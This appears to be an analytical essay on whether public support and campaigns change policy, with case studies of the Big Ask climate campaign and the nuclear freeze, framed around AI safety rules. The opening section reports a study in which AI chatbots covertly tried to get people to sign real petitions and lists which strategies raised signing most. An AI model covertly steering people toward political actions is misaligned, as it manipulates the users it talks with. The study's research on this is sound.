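*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same experiments. British adults, 8,000 in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026, chatted with an AI system for an average of seven minutes. In most conversations the system tried to get the person to sign a real petition, without revealing that aim. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and facial recognition. The control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling.

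To sign the petition, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. Even so, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to direct money to the organisation, by 11.3 and 6.1 points respectively.

Versions of the conversation that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five AI systems with three sets of instructions. Across them, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means the two effects were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

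These correlations compare versions of the conversation, so they do not show that a person's attitude is unrelated to whether she signs. They are also imprecise, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The results for information are more convincing because they follow the same pattern in both experiments. In the first, telling the AI systems to give people facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions. But signing rose by about 12 points when the systems were told to give facts, compared with 13 under other instructions. In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how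 they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the system combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

In an exploratory analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A new fact can give an unconvinced person a reason to reconsider, but someone who already agrees may only need a prompt, a plan or a convenient link to act. This pattern fits the older distinction between persuading and mobilising.

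All the persuaders were AI systems, so the result may not hold for human persuaders. A friend who asks for a signature is harder to refuse than a chatbot and can ask again later. The participants were also paid, and they saw the petition as soon as the conversation ended. Writing to a representative or changing one's vote takes more effort than signing a petition, and the experiments did not test either.

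### Why a popular policy can fail

A government has little reason to adopt a policy that most voters like if few of them would vote differently because of it. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 800 favour a rule on AI and 200 oppose it. If the opponents care more, so that 10% of them but only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the rule, a lawmaker gains 8 votes by backing it and 20 by opposing it.

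If 50 typical opponents became typical supporters, her calculation would not change, because about 15 of the remaining opponents would still vote on the issue, against 8 or 9 supporters. If instead another 16 of the original supporters came to care enough to vote on it, 24 supporters would do so, against 20 opponents. A speaker may therefore achieve more by making the issue matter to relatives who already agree than by converting a sceptic.

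Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. If one campaign raises support by 5 points and its rival lowers it by 5, an experiment on either would find an effect, but national polls would not move. Flat polls therefore do not prove that a campaign is useless, because support might have fallen without it. Once opponents respond, support may not rise even if an experiment found that the campaign works. Opponents may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the proposal, by offering voters another policy that seems to solve the same problem.

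### Whether policy follows public opinion

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. In about two-thirds of the cases where policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion. Policy matched opinion more often when the change in opinion was large and stable, and on issues that people cared about. Page and Shapiro concluded in 1983 that opinion often influences policy, and more than policy influences opinion. However, two-thirds is not far above the half that coincidence might produce, and an event such as a war can change both opinion and policy.

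In 2014 Page and Martin Gilens reached a much bleaker conclusion. They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with the preferences of middle-income people, high-income people and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for what the rich and the interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Gallup found the same 80% support for AI safety rules in general.

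Critics accept most of these data but dispute what they mean. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Because the two groups agree so often, it is very hard to tell which one the government is following. Average citizens may often get the policies they want, whether or not the government is responding to them in particular.

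Part of the dispute comes from using two standards, whether policy responds to public opinion and whether it matches what the majority wants. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips showed in 2012 that an American state is much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents support it. Yet across 39 policies, the states did what the majority wanted only about half the time. Both findings can be true if a policy typically needs well over 50% support before a state adopts it. States followed opinion more closely on issues that had received more attention.

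These studies suggest that a large and lasting rise in support for AI rules would make a law more likely, especially if voters cared about the issue. They give no reason to think that majority support would be enough. They also cannot show how much any campaign contributed; that requires looking at particular cases.

### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, started the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 for a British law requiring annual cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. Supporters sent postcards asking their MPs to sign an early day motion, which lets MPs record their support but seldom leads to a debate. Margaret Beckett, then environment secretary, said no new law was needed. The government announced a climate bill in its legislative programme in November 2006, and MPs approved the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008.

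The table combines figures from Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* with the final total from Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008).

| Date | People who had contacted their MP or backed the campaign | MPs who had signed the motion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | not reported | over 200 |
| May 2006 | 100,000 | about 300 |
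| 1 September 2006 | not reported | 380 |
| November 2006 | 130,000 | 412 |
| July 2007 | over 170,000 | – |
| October 2008 | over 200,000 | – |

About 130,000 people had taken part in the campaign by the time the 412 MPs had signed. Accounts often mention 200,000 people alongside the 412 signatures, but that total includes those who took part later, when the campaign was trying to strengthen the bill.

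The campaigners believed that about 200 postcards were enough to make an MP sign. The first 200 MPs, who signed within seven weeks of the launch, probably needed far fewer. At 200 postcards each, they would have needed 40,000 in total, but at the end of 2005 the organisers were still aiming to sign up 40,000 people by the end of 2006. Many of these early signatories presumably agreed already. Postcards may have mattered more for the later ones, but by then their party leaders were also taking up the issue.

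Carter and Jacobs (2014), in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, give most weight to competition between the parties. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to improve his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill, which the Liberal Democrats also supported. Within six weeks the new environment secretary, David Miliband, promised legislation. He had said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea."

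Cameron's support put pressure on the government to act and made it safer to do so. Climate policies raise costs for some voters and businesses, and in 2000 the Conservatives had backed protesters who blockaded fuel supplies over petrol prices. Once the Conservatives also wanted a climate law, ministers no longer had to fear that the party would attack them for passing one. Miliband could use this to win over sceptical cabinet colleagues. All the insiders Carter and Jacobs interviewed considered Cameron's role critical.

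Voters' priorities are a weaker explanation. Between mid-2007 and mid-2010, only 5–10% of people named the environment as one of the main issues facing Britain, far fewer than named the economy. Carter and Jacobs argue that the parties were responding to campaigners and to concerns about their own image, rather than to any large group of voters. So a government can act on an issue that few voters prioritise if party leaders have their own reasons to compete over it.

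Other explanations also have some support. Scientists' warnings had become more severe, and the government was about to miss its own emissions target. Some large companies had asked for stricter policy. The economist Nicholas Stern argued in a review that early action would cost much less than climate change. His review had a large effect on the debate and may have helped to strengthen the law, but he published it more than two weeks after Miliband's promise, so it cannot explain the decision to have a law.

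Ministers also created some of the pressure on themselves. Gordon Brown, then chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street in December 2005 and encouraged them to organise a mass campaign, which would make it easier for the government to act. Tony Blair's office also encouraged the companies to write their public letter. Counting postcards therefore doesn't show whether the government gave in to the campaign or wanted an excuse to act.

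Neither account is fully independent. The academic political scientist Neil Carter wrote one with Michael Jacobs, who advised Brown on climate change from 2004 to 2010, and the other with Mike Childs, who helped to run the Big Ask. The article with Jacobs gives ministers a larger role, while the one with Childs puts more weight on the campaign. But both credit Friends of the Earth with the idea of the bill and treat Cameron's endorsement as decisive.

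The campaign may therefore have most clearly influenced the choice of policy. Cameron would have wanted some green cause anyway, and in July 2006 Miliband was considering personal carbon allowances instead. Friends of the Earth had a draft bill ready, had gathered support for it in every party, and had built relationships with people close to Cameron. It had also avoided saying how Britain should cut emissions, so MPs who disagreed about nuclear power could all sign.

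Friends of the Earth groups ran versions of the campaign in other European countries with less immediate success, which gives some idea of how much the circumstances mattered. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft climate law, but the government withdrew it shortly before the 2010 election. By then the financial crisis had reduced interest in the climate, and the Friends of the Earth groups were smaller than the British one, so the comparison cannot separate out the effect of party competition. Several countries later passed climate laws, but Carter and Childs leave open whether the campaigns contributed.

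British campaigners also failed to get some of what they wanted. The Act included a target of an 80% cut by 2050, up from 60% in the original bill, but not the annual targets that had been the campaign's central demand. In 2009, 189 MPs signed a House of Commons motion, *Targets For 2020 In The Climate Change Act 2008* (2009), calling for a 42% cut by 2020, though four later withdrew. The government set the target at 34%, with a possible increase if the European Union did more. That October, according to Chatterton's *1010 Vote* (2009), 10,000 people asked their MPs to support a motion for faster cuts, which lost by 297 votes to 226. The government did offer some extra money and effort.

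For the UK superintelligence bill, the equivalent of Cameron's endorsement would be support from an opposition leader who saw an advantage in outdoing the government on AI safety.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had far more public support than the Big Ask, but never got the agreement it asked for. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists took the proposal to town meetings, churches, unions and professional bodies they already belonged to. In western Massachusetts they collected over 12,000 signatures to put it on the ballot, and won in 59 of 62 towns.

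The nuclear freeze campaign spread quickly, as Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. In June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn the proposal won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that about 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

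It is harder to say how much of this support the campaign created. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, cites a March 1982 poll in which 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the campaign. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported a freeze without having heard of the campaign. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* attributes the growth in support to frustration with the lack of progress in arms talks. The campaign may have done more to organise existing supporters than to change minds.

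The support was also less firm than the polls suggested. The day after the 1982 votes, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* argued that Americans had always opposed agreements that would leave their country weaker or rely on Soviet promises. The foundation opposed the freeze, but other evidence supports its point. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of President Reagan's arms policies and would also support a freeze under the right conditions. The wider public gave similar answers.

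In April 1982, the Federation of American Scientists thought the nuclear freeze movement might punish legislators who opposed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected one. According to Maar, politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then compromised on the resolution.

The Democrats backed a nuclear freeze in the 1984 presidential election, but Reagan, who had opposed it for two years, won with about 59% of the vote. If voters' opinions matched the earlier polls, only 28% of them did not support a freeze. Even if all of that 28% voted for Reagan, the other 31 points of his 59, more than half of his vote, must have come from people who supported a freeze. They may have cared more about the economy, or believed that he would reduce the danger in another way.

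The White House worked hard to give them that impression. In April 1982 an aide, Red Cavaney, advised against mocking supporters of the freeze, because their views might have deep moral roots. The administration set up a group to counter the campaign, and officials travelled the country to speak against it, presenting military strength and arms reduction as a better way to prevent nuclear war. In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against missiles, which Maar thinks took away much of the movement's momentum. But Reagan also claimed, without evidence, that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign.

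The administration had already borrowed an idea from protesters in Europe. In November 1981 it offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Many observers thought the offer was designed to be refused. A government can thus adopt a campaign's language, and even its demand, to weaken the campaign.

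Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement failed. *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that it did not achieve its ultimate goal, partly because Reagan's proposals went further than a freeze. Wittner argues that it succeeded indirectly. In April 1982, a month after senators announced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Other historians believe Reagan had wanted to abolish them all along.

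Wittner also points to personal contact between Western peace campaigners and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Gorbachev often met campaigners, including leaders of the freeze movement, and said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He then agreed to deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but he also had strong reasons of his own to spend less on arms, including a failing economy.

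The timing is better evidence that the movement changed Reagan's language than that it led to the treaties. His language changed within weeks of the resolution, while the movement was growing. The first major treaty came in 1987, long after press coverage had fallen away, when the campaign had shrunk so much that it was merging with another organisation.
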